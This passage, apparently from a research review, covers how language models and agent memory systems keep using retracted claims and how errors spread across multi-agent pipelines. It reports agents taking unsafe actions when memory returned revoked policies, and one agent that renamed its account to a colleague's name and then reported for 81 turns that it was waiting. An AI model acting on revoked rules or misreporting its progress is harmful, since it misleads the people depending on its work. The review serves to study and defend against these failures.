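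These low rates don't cover reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Yang and Jia left them out because such models frequently correct themselves in that working.

### The continued influence of withdrawn claims

People also keep using information after a correction. In the classic experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read about a warehouse fire. One group read an early message suggesting that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, then a later message saying the closet had been empty. A comparison group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group was more likely to use the flammable materials to explain the fire.

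An immediate correction worked no better than a later one. Johnson and Seifert found that giving people another explanation to replace the discredited one did reduce the effect. If A withdraws its account of the ignored warning and offers no other, readers lose their explanation of why the fire was so deadly.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, closely replicated the experiment with 44 French speakers and found the same effect. They also describe a less clear-cut result from a 2019 study by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers. In that study, the comparison group also read about the paint and gas cylinders, but only in a sentence explaining that the closet reported to contain them had been empty. The two groups referred to the paint and cylinders equally often, so mentioning the idea may have been enough to make people use it. This creates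 a dilemma for publishers, because repeating a withdrawn claim in a notice makes the notice easier for software to act on but may also lead people to keep using the claim.

Warnings help people only partly, much as instructions did for the models. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the continued influence effect made people rely less on outdated information, but they still used it to some extent. The effect isn't universal. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted claims affect what people think of a person, and suggests that a claim may persist mainly when it fits with everything else they have read.

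*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) is the closest direct test in language models. Ding gave nine open models 200 short texts, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The models then completed the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence said that a dinner was on Thursday, so "Thursday" still appeared but had nothing to do with the meeting.

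In eight of the nine models, the original statement still affected the prediction after it was corrected, multiplying the odds of Thursday against Monday by about 1.8 to 10 compared with the control. Monday could still have been much more likely, so this doesn't mean the models usually answered "Thursday". The texts also supplied a replacement, which many retractions don't. Ding tested no closed models, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters.

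When language models keep relying on a retracted claim, the cause is probably different from the one in people. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested 435 readers of an invented news report and argue that people reason from a mental picture of the event that they have only partly updated. A standard language model computes an internal state for each word as it reads, and it can use that state when processing later words. A later correction affects what the model computes from then on but does not change the earlier states.

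Ding therefore concludes that adding a correction is a weaker remedy than removing the corrected text. But removing that text alone may not be enough. When Ding stopped the final answer from directly using the original sentence, the pull towards Thursday stayed the same in six models. The words after that sentence, including the correction itself, already carried information about the old value.

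*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows formally that, to remove a passage properly, a system must recompute the internal states for that passage and everything after it. Software that saves those states to avoid processing a long document twice would have to discard them from A's report onwards and run the model again without the report.

The model's own earlier sentences need the same treatment. If it has already written that the owner had been warned, a fresh run that includes this sentence will still contain the claim. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) suggests that adding a caveat to the sentence may not be enough. Researchers read 48 written explanations of models' recommendations, and in 25 of them the model noted a limitation of a passage it had read but relied on it anyway. One model acknowledged that a passage showed only a correlation, then used it to justify publishing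 a text after a single proofread. The researchers did not choose the 48 at random, so the proportion may not be typical.

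## Agent memory that still returns withdrawn records

Removing a withdrawn report from a model's context does little if the agent's memory later restores the claim. Whether that happens depends on the memory software, and several widely used systems return records they have already marked as invalid.

### How records get in and out

A memory system typically uses a language model to extract short facts from conversations or documents as they arrive. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes how Mem0, one of the most popular, extracts facts, merges duplicates and updates conflicting records. Another system, Cognee, builds a graph of entities and the relationships between them.

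To find records later, most systems convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They convert the question too, and often rank records by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

Here q and r are the embeddings of the question and the record. The software then gives the model the text of the top few records, often five or ten. The formula doesn't include a record's date or whether it has been withdrawn. Some systems add a bonus for recent records, which moves old records down the list but doesn't exclude them.

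*TransMem* (2026) notes that the Zep memory system invalidates outdated facts, rather than deleting them, to preserve their provenance. Deleting old records would be simpler but would lose the history.

Automatic deletion can also remove unrelated facts. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) rebuilt a published method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes related records whenever a new one arrives. The method worked very well with a large model. With a smaller one, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new record didn't mention, and the search results contained no old or new version of 13% of the test facts.

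Provenance alone doesn't show whether a record is still valid. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link from a memory to its source stays correct even after a newer version of the source withdraws the content. For example, if source A reports a warning and later withdraws it, a record that A reported the warning is still accurate.

### Three ways to lose a revocation

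Shen and colleagues tested Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee and found three kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happens | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The software stores the new information but leaves the old record unmarked | Cognee, LangMem and Mem0, when they had to detect the change from text |
| Recorded but hidden | The database marks the old record, but search results omit the mark | Zep |
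| Visible but not enforced | Search returns the old record along with its mark, and the agent still receives the text | Graphiti by default; Mem0 with a filter switched off |

Developers using Graphiti can filter out records marked as withdrawn. Zep runs on the same engine, but its search results don't show which records to remove, so developers can't filter them the same way.

Murshed independently found the same fault in Graphiti. Graphiti correctly marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search did not use those marks and ranked the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. Moving the valid records to the top raised this to 83.3%.

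Documentation isn't a reliable guide to how memory systems handle withdrawn records. Mem0's developers wrote that it deletes contradicted memories, but Shen and colleagues found that it kept them, either with an expiry date or unmarked. Murshed found that an older release of Mem0 checked whether a new fact should replace an old one, but a later release dropped this check. A newsroom would therefore have to retest its memory system after every upgrade.

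### Agents that followed revoked policies

Shen and colleagues wrote nine scenarios for their main experiment. Most paired a revoked company policy that allowed something harmful with a current policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. The researchers stored both policies and marked the old one as revoked, so the systems didn't have to detect the change. They then asked an ordinary question, gave the search results to an agent and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models, for 810 trials per configuration.

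The two configurations that returned the revoked record were Graphiti as shipped and Mem0 after the researchers had switched off the filter that normally hides expired records. Both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of the 1,620 trials (43.1%).

With its default filter on, Mem0 returned no revoked records and agents took no unsafe actions. LangMem and Cognee had deleted the old policies, and Zep wasn't in this part of the study because its interface can't store an already revoked fact. For systems as shipped, the result therefore applies only to Graphiti, where the rate of unsafe actions was 44.2%.

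The researchers also tried several defences on the two configurations.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filtering out revoked records at the store | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the search results didn't show which policy had been superseded. With Gemma-3-27B, the unsafe rate rose from 38.9% to 43.3%. The check on the output still let many unsafe actions through, even though the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which it wouldn't have in real use.

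The 43.1% average combines two groups of scenarios. In four scenarios, the agent's standing instructions didn't mention the action, and agents took the unsafe option 81.0% of the time. In the other five, the instructions explicitly forbade it, and the rate was 12.9%, mostly because of one scenario about deleting backups. The groups differed in other ways, so the prohibition may not explain the whole gap. The first group is the closer comparison for a news agent, because a news agent is unlikely to have a standing rule about one factory owner. The comparison is still imperfect, since repeating a claim isn't the same as approving a software release.

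More capable models weren't consistently safer. Grok-4-Fast had the lowest unsafe rate at 15.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 33.3%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest at 60.0%.

The filter's perfect score also depended on agents writing nothing back to memory. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers took cases where an agent had chosen the unsafe action and saved that decision as an ordinary record. The next agent then made the unsafe choice 71.6% of the time, even with the filter on, because nobody had revoked the new record. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it stored only 12% of them, and the rate of unsafe choices was 7.5%. To revoke such records, a system needs a record of what they were derived from. *PACMI* (2026) and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) address this problem.

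### Why the old record can come first

Murshed studied the ranking problem using Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" names Sagan but neither team, so the old and new records match it about equally well. Across 468 test facts, similarity search ranked an outdated record first 53% of the time. Most facts had two versions in the store, so picking one at random would give about the same result.

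In Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the old record ranked first every time. They suggest that the revoked policies used more absolute wording, such as "must be blocked" where the replacement had "are monitored", and that similarity search ranks such wording higher. But they wrote only nine scenarios, so the result may depend heavily on those particular texts.

A retraction could easily produce the same lopsided ranking for another reason. A question about whether the owner knew of the danger closely matches the record "the owner had been warned", but not a bare notice that A has retracted its report on the fire, so the notice may not even rank in the top ten results.

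When the model receives both the current and the outdated record, it often can't tell which is current, because applications usually pass on only the text and leave the dates and status marks in the database. Murshed measured the effect of outdated records by comparing two memory systems. For each of 468 questions, both systems returned the same current fact first, but one also returned outdated versions further down the list.

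| Model | Current version only | With outdated versions | With outdated versions and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Putting the right record first isn't enough if the wrong ones are returned with it. Showing the year of each record almost completely solved the problem and added hardly any overhead.

Dates work less well for retractions. In the factory example, B's rewrite is newer than A's report, so a model that uses the latest record on the warning will use B's. The model needs information that A withdrew its report and that B relied on it, and the dates of the two stories don't provide either fact. Murshed's benchmark leaves out corrections of this kind, in which someone later says that an earlier statement was wrong.

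An agent may not use a correct record even when its memory returns it. In a difficult test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent's memory returned the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### Detecting a change from plain text

Shen and colleagues also tested whether each system could detect from ordinary prose, which is how most news retractions arrive, that one policy had replaced another. Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios and kept both policies. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six.

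Missing the revocation didn't always lead to harm. Agents took the unsafe action in about 5% of trials on Cognee, 10% on Graphiti and 45% on Zep. The stored facts may sometimes have kept enough of the original wording for the model to detect that the policy had changed.

To record a revocation, the software must first detect that two texts concern the same fact, which is harder when names are shortened, as they often are in news stories. When later statements in Murshed's test used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, a memory that matched records by similarity put the current fact first 51.3% of the time, down from 85.9%. A memory that looked for exact names fell from 97.2% to 16.9%.

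Shen and colleagues built a guard that tries to catch what the memory system misses. It checks search results before the agent sees them and first removes any record marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that seem to conflict, starting with how many meaningful words they share:

overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

W(x) is the set of meaningful words in record x. If two records' sets overlap by at least 0.45 and the records contain opposite words, different numbers or different amounts of negation, the guard treats them as conflicting and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

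The guard can handle an updated death toll. It would withhold "12 people died in the fire" once "13 people died in the fire" is recorded, because the two sentences share most of their words but have different numbers. However, it would miss a bare retraction such as "Newspaper A has retracted its report on the factory fire". That sentence has no meaningful words in common with "The owner had been warned", so the overlap is 0 and memory would still return the claim about the warning.

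On the plain-text policies, the guard eliminated unsafe actions on Mem0 but reduced them only from 45% to 39% on Zep. On Cognee and Graphiti, it did slightly worse than no defence. It also withheld 22 of the 132 current records across the six configurations, or one in six. In the factory story, withholding a current record could hide the coroner's death toll.

When an earlier version of the guard couldn't determine which record was newer, it relied on the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

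### When nobody announces the change

A record can go out of date without any text mentioning the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should infer that the cycling has stopped, at least for now.

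Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, the second is incorrectly worded as if it does, and the third asks for help with a task that depends on that fact, such as planning the week's commute. The best existing model in the May 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Five existing memory systems, all using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%.

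Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, which scored 68.0%. Before storing new information, it checks whether that information invalidates older records. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, reached 73.6% in August with StateAuditor, which checks a drafted answer against changes in memory and rewrites the answer if necessary.

| System | Direct question | Question with a false assumption | Practical request | Overall |
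|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| StateAuditor | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted it when the question was worded as if the fact were still true. Suzgun and colleagues found the same weakness in news chatbots.

The overall scores come from different models and judges, so small differences mean little. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt CUPMem with another model, it scored 51.7%, compared with 52.0% for their own system. Two higher figures aren't comparable with the 73.6%. Sun and He reported 87.9% for a version that saw all three questions at once, which they treat as an upper bound. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 88.8% in *TRACE*, but only on the harder half of the scenarios, which they had adapted for an agent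 rejoining a team. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems. On the direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time but ranked the old information first in 88.2% of cases. When the question contained a false assumption, LightMem failed in 99% of the cases where it had retrieved the new information. Much of the trouble began when LightMem stored the new information. It often found the old record then, but marked only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

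A system that looks harder for outdated facts may also reject valid ones. An earlier version of StateAuditor caught 97.5% of real changes in a separate test, but wrongly flagged 5% to 58% of unchanged facts, depending on the type of case. The newer version cut false alarms to 0% to 5% and caught 87.5% of real changes. It still rewrote 80% of correct answers, mostly to add a question asking the user for confirmation. Limiting it to actual repairs reduced that to 3%, and its STALE score fell only slightly, to 72.3%.

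### From policies and personal facts to news archives

These studies used company policies, personal facts and Wikidata entries, and none tested an archive of retracted news. The same software faults should occur in a news archive, because a search that ignores revocation marks will ignore them whatever the record is about, but the percentages are much less likely to be the same.

News should be easier than STALE in one respect, because a retraction notice is explicit, whereas the user with the broken leg never mentions cycling. Memory systems can handle explicit updates quite well. In *TEPA* (2026), a system that revoked replaced facts answered 89.0% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% when it didn't revoke them. A simple rule of keeping the latest value also scored 89.0%. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that their more elaborate checks gave no consistent benefit when replacements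 were explicit.

But keeping the latest value works only if a newer value replaces the old one, and A's retraction withdraws the warning without replacing it. Policies are also easier to handle because a company can decide which one is in force, whereas A has no authority over B's copy of the story.

The policy tests also don't check whether a claim survives when it loses one of several sources. This matters for any memory that merges duplicates. If A and C both report 12 deaths, the software may store the toll once, with only A as its source. Revoking everything from A would then remove a figure that the coroner had confirmed.

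Memory systems could also mishandle records that are reinstated. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven systems and found that all of them did worse on a test where facts changed over time, by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy was lowest, at 47.3%, on cases labelled "rollback", presumably ones in which a change is later undone.

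## How an early error passes down a chain of agents

An agent can repeat a withdrawn claim it never stored, because the previous agent in the pipeline may pass it on. Later agents often see only what earlier agents wrote, so they miss any retraction notice on the source's page. By the time the claim reaches the last agent, it may be part of a calculation or an argument.

Most experiments on this problem plant a false statement and follow it down the chain. None of the experiments below withdraws a source partway through. A withdrawn claim may be true, but it should spread much as a planted false one does, because later agents have no reason to doubt what they receive.

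### From a wrong number to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer has no access to the filings.

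They illustrate the problem with a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold.

| Agent | What its text contains | What someone would need to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion (the correct figure is $63.1 billion) | The filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose by 8.3% | The filing and the previous year's figure |
| Writer | Supply-chain disruption pushed costs up by 8.3% | Both figures, and evidence about the cause |
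| Reviewer | Approval of the analysis as sound | The same evidence, which the reviewer doesn't have |

Comparing two numbers is enough to catch the error at the first step, but after that the error also affects statements that don't contain the original number. In the illustration, an 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, costs of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%. Correcting only the $71.2 billion in the finished report would then leave in the false claim that costs rose and the explanation for it.

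Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. To check each stage for these errors, they had GPT-4o judge which claims looked suspicious without seeing the right answers, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with known correct values.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
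|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer's step made little difference, probably because the reviewer mostly approved the text it received.

Part of the decline may have a harmless explanation. A short report can't include every figure, and neither method can find a number that the writer has left out. In a later experiment with another model and no checking, Singh and Pawar found that 92.2% of the planted numbers were still in the text after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. If the first pipeline dropped numbers at a similar rate, the program found nearly all of those that remained. But the report could still contain a percentage or an explanation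 based on a dropped number.

A better model doesn't fully solve the problem. Singh and Pawar asked four other models to find the errors at the first stage, where this is easiest. Llama 3 70B found 51.4%, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. All four were better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts, because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a wrong dollar amount can be plausible.

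These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and the study covers only financial reports. Newer models would probably find more of the errors. But no model can tell from the text alone that a plausible number is wrong, unless it knows the right one. Nor can a model detect a retraction from the text alone, since "the owner had been warned" reads the same before and after newspaper A withdraws its report.

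### Gates between agents

A gate checks one agent's output before the next agent receives it. *Maat*, a 2026 paper on a system of gates, explains why they might be needed. If four agents each get their part right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the whole pipeline is right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. *Maat* treats this formula only as a rough guide, because later agents reuse earlier output and can build a coherent story around one mistake.

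Singh and Pawar compared three versions of their pipeline, all using the same kind of number-matching program.

| Version | Planted errors left in the final report | Reports with no planted errors | Quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| A gate at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

This is strong evidence that the gates work, but much weaker evidence that a final check doesn't. The final check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. A real newsroom could hold the story or send it back to the writer. The experiment therefore tests both when the check happens and whether errors can be corrected.

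The gates raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. The lower quality score seems to come mainly from gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correct one the gate supplied. The score measured only internal consistency, so it gave no credit for accuracy. When a source has been retracted, a gap is often the right result.

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors get through. They multiply the shares that each gate missed:

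P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This predicts that about 37 of the 346 errors (11%) would get past all three gates, but 80 (23.1%) did. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the 16.2% of errors left in the final reports. That figure excludes errors that the gates missed but that disappeared for other reasons, so 23.1% is the fairer comparison.

Multiplying the three rates assumes that the gates miss errors independently. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two together caught only five of those. Independent gates would have caught about 48. This is probably because all three ran the same program and missed the same kinds of errors, such as numbers written in an unexpected format. A second gate would probably catch more of the errors the first one missed if it worked differently, for example by reopening the source.

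The later gates were still useful because agents often kept numbers that the first gate had flagged. The first gate flagged 261 errors, but about 243 planted numbers were still in the analyst's text. The gate must have flagged at least 158 of those, though the analyst may have mentioned some only to reject them.

The last gate caught only 10.7% of all 346 errors, but most had been removed before reaching it, so it caught a larger share of those that remained. Singh and Pawar conclude from the 10.7% figure that the gate is barely worth having. The table gives approximate counts calculated from their percentages.

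| Gate | Planted errors in the text it checked | Errors it caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

Errors seem harder to catch in prose, but far fewer than 90% were impossible to catch. The first gate is still the best place to start, because it can stop an error before other agents build on it.

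A newsroom would struggle to copy these gates directly because they compared numbers with values already known to be correct, which reporters seldom have for breaking news. A gate that compared the factory story with a saved copy of A's report would let the withdrawn warning through at every handoff. To catch it, the gate would have to check whether A's report had been retracted, which would require a record that the sentence came from A.

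Singh and Pawar also recommend a gate before anything enters an agent's memory, and another wherever a system combines the work of parallel agents. The automated site in the factory example would need the second kind, since it combines reports from A, B and C.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors are easy to count but may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. The typical error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

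In one run from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. Although the screen had twice shown evidence of the mistake, the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice an error and recover. The AI model Claude also did all the labelling, although the team compared its labels with human ones for 88 runs. In 37 of those, Claude placed the error's origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

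Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A pipeline instructed to rely on A's report has the same problem, because restarting it after the retraction will bring the warning back.

Some chains do reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved one. In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score for unsupported content depends partly on how closely an answer resembles a set of reference facts, so some of the improvement may come from changes in wording.

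The agents in this study could return to the original question, whereas Singh and Pawar's reviewer could see only the finished prose, which may explain part of the difference. The questions also covered general knowledge, so a later model could use its training to correct an earlier error. It couldn't do this for a news report that a publisher withdrew last week.

### Why an agent accepts the previous answer

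Giving every agent the original evidence may not stop an early error from spreading, because agents don't always use that evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions along with good evidence, such as the passages that contained the answer, and compared their answers with and without a draft from another agent. They tested five models on five sets of questions, including reading comprehension and database queries.

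Across all the models, the agent could answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases, but it got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. About 90% of the 297 reversals happened when the draft was wrong. Since the 2,667 cases also include many with a correct draft, the error rate with a wrong draft must be higher than 11.1%.

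In 77 of 82 reversals that the team examined, the agent gave the same wrong answer as the draft, so having more to read doesn't fully explain the errors. Many agents cited the correct evidence in their written reasoning but still followed the draft.

Gong and colleagues tested several explanations. Agents didn't seem to be deferring to a teammate, because calling the draft "unverified tool output" made no clear difference. Reading the draft first wasn't the only cause either, since agents that had already answered alone still switched to the wrong answer. Telling agents to put the evidence first didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The team couldn't determine whether the models ignore their own evidence or give too much weight to a stated answer.

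Pointing out exactly where the draft was wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. This suggests that a pipeline should pass on a specific message, such as "A has withdrawn its report that the owner had been warned", and not just a reminder that sources can be unreliable.

Hiding all drafts would be a poor solution, because removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. If a system removed only suspicious drafts, at least 66% of those it removed would have to be wrong to avoid lowering overall accuracy on the database questions, where 61% of all drafts were wrong. On a set where only 13% of drafts were wrong, that threshold rose to 94%.

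Papers on errors in agent chains have also misreported some details of earlier work. Gong and colleagues cite Jamshidi and colleagues as showing that invented content compounds across stages, but the main result of the Jamshidi study is close to the opposite.

### Agreement among agents

An agent may be even more likely to defer to others when several of them agree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw answers from six simulated colleagues and answered again. In the baseline condition, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

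| Change measured | Mixed colleagues | Unanimous colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer becomes wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all wrong) |
| Wrong answer becomes right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all right) |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Unanimous wrong answers raised harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right answers raised helpful changes by 18.8 points.

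The baseline exaggerates that contrast. The right answer already had the most support in the mixed group, so making the group unanimously right changed less than making it unanimously wrong. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder too. The models also varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer.

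A general prompt to reflect and revise reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the colleagues were wrong, but it also reduced helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when they were all right. The prompt made the models less likely to change in either case, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

So in the factory story, a model may have to weigh a retraction notice against reports from several agents that have already repeated the warning. Their agreement adds no independent support if they all relied on A's report or B's rewrite, but a model that receives only their conclusions can't determine whether they did.

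Debate between agents is supposed to expose such mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage relevant to the question to one, two or all three agents in a debate. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. The team compared each debate with a simple vote among three separate answers from the same model, supplying the false passage for as many answers as there were misinformed agents in the debate.

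Debates with one misinformed agent were never significantly better than the simple vote, though they looked fairly robust. On questions of moral judgment, debates that ended in a vote were 7 to 12 points less accurate than the simple vote. Debates looked robust because the two agents who hadn't read the false passage could outvote the one who had, but discussion also gave that agent a chance to persuade them.

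When two or three agents were misinformed, discussion was often more accurate than the simple vote, by up to 24 points. But a debate among three misinformed agents was always 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that had never seen the false passage.

Dilution won't help much in a newsroom where every agent works from the same reports. If they all read A's story before the retraction, they are in the same position as three misinformed agents. Adding agents helps only if some of them have different evidence, such as the coroner's count.

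The misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with the others more often, not because they were especially persuasive. The other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of disagreements when that agent spoke last, but in no more than 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when agents voted, with no significant loss when the information was true. This warning worked better than the general warnings in Gong's study, perhaps because it made agents doubt a passage before they had formed an answer. The second remedy was an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, when the others had already stated their answers. It never improved accuracy.

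The debate results probably show the problem at its worst, because the team used only false passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. This excluded more than half of the passages the team had written.

### When errors circulate in a network

In some teams, agents read each other's messages over several rounds, so an error can return to the agent that first made it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. An error grows at first if

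β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here β is the chance that, in one round, an agent with the error passes it to an agent that reads its output. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. A is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network multiplies an error that keeps circulating through it.

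Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with three workers who never talk to each other. The largest eigenvalue of that network is √3, about 1.73. For one such team, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the rate at which an agent passes the error to another, at 0.42 and δ, the rate at which agents drop it, at 0.08. The error should spread, because 0.42 × 1.73 = 0.73 is far above 0.08. The number of agents with the error would at first grow by a factor of about 1 − 0.08 + 0.73 = 1.65 per round. If nothing else changed, agents would have to drop the error about 73% of the time to stop that growth.

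If all four agents read each other, the eigenvalue rises to 3. The estimates for a team of this kind were β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10, so β times the eigenvalue is 0.78, which is higher than δ. Each message was less likely to spread the error than in the first team, but the agents exchanged more messages.

The condition doesn't work for a one-way pipeline. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the eigenvalue is zero and the formula predicts no growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues put a meaningless codeword into a one-way chain of five agents, it reached 92% of them on average. An error needs to pass each agent only once to reach the end, so for most news pipelines the share of errors that gets past each gate is a better guide than the eigenvalue. The formula is more relevant to teams like the one Kraishan and colleagues built, where an editor can send work back.

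The formula also doesn't show how far an error will spread in a limited time. With a defence switched on, β in the coordinator's team fell to 0.07 and δ to zero. The formula still predicts growth, since 0.12 is more than zero, but the error reached only 18% of the agents by the end, compared with 80% without the defence. Xie and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic for early analysis.

How far an error spreads depends on where it starts. In two teams with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one team and 16% in the other. A team like this would therefore benefit most from checking the coordinator's messages before they reach other agents.

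In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of six widely used agent frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, including those assigned to review the work. Models generally follow their instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a message might not spread as easily.

Their defence splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It can look up uncertain claims. If evidence contradicts a claim, the system holds the message and returns it to the sender with that evidence for a rewrite, a step they call rollback. In the main tests, the strictest version kept the planted error out of the final output in 94% of runs.

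With blocking and rollback removed but detection left on, the figure was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. The system used nearly five times as many tokens to find errors that it then let through. The 94% comes from a broader set of tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Some agent memories have the same flaw when they mark a record as revoked and return it anyway.

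Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds up around them. They report that about one round had used the error when a correction came at the second step, compared with about four when it came at the sixth. This evidence shows that late corrections leave more to repair, but not whether they are less likely to succeed.

### News stories rewritten again and again

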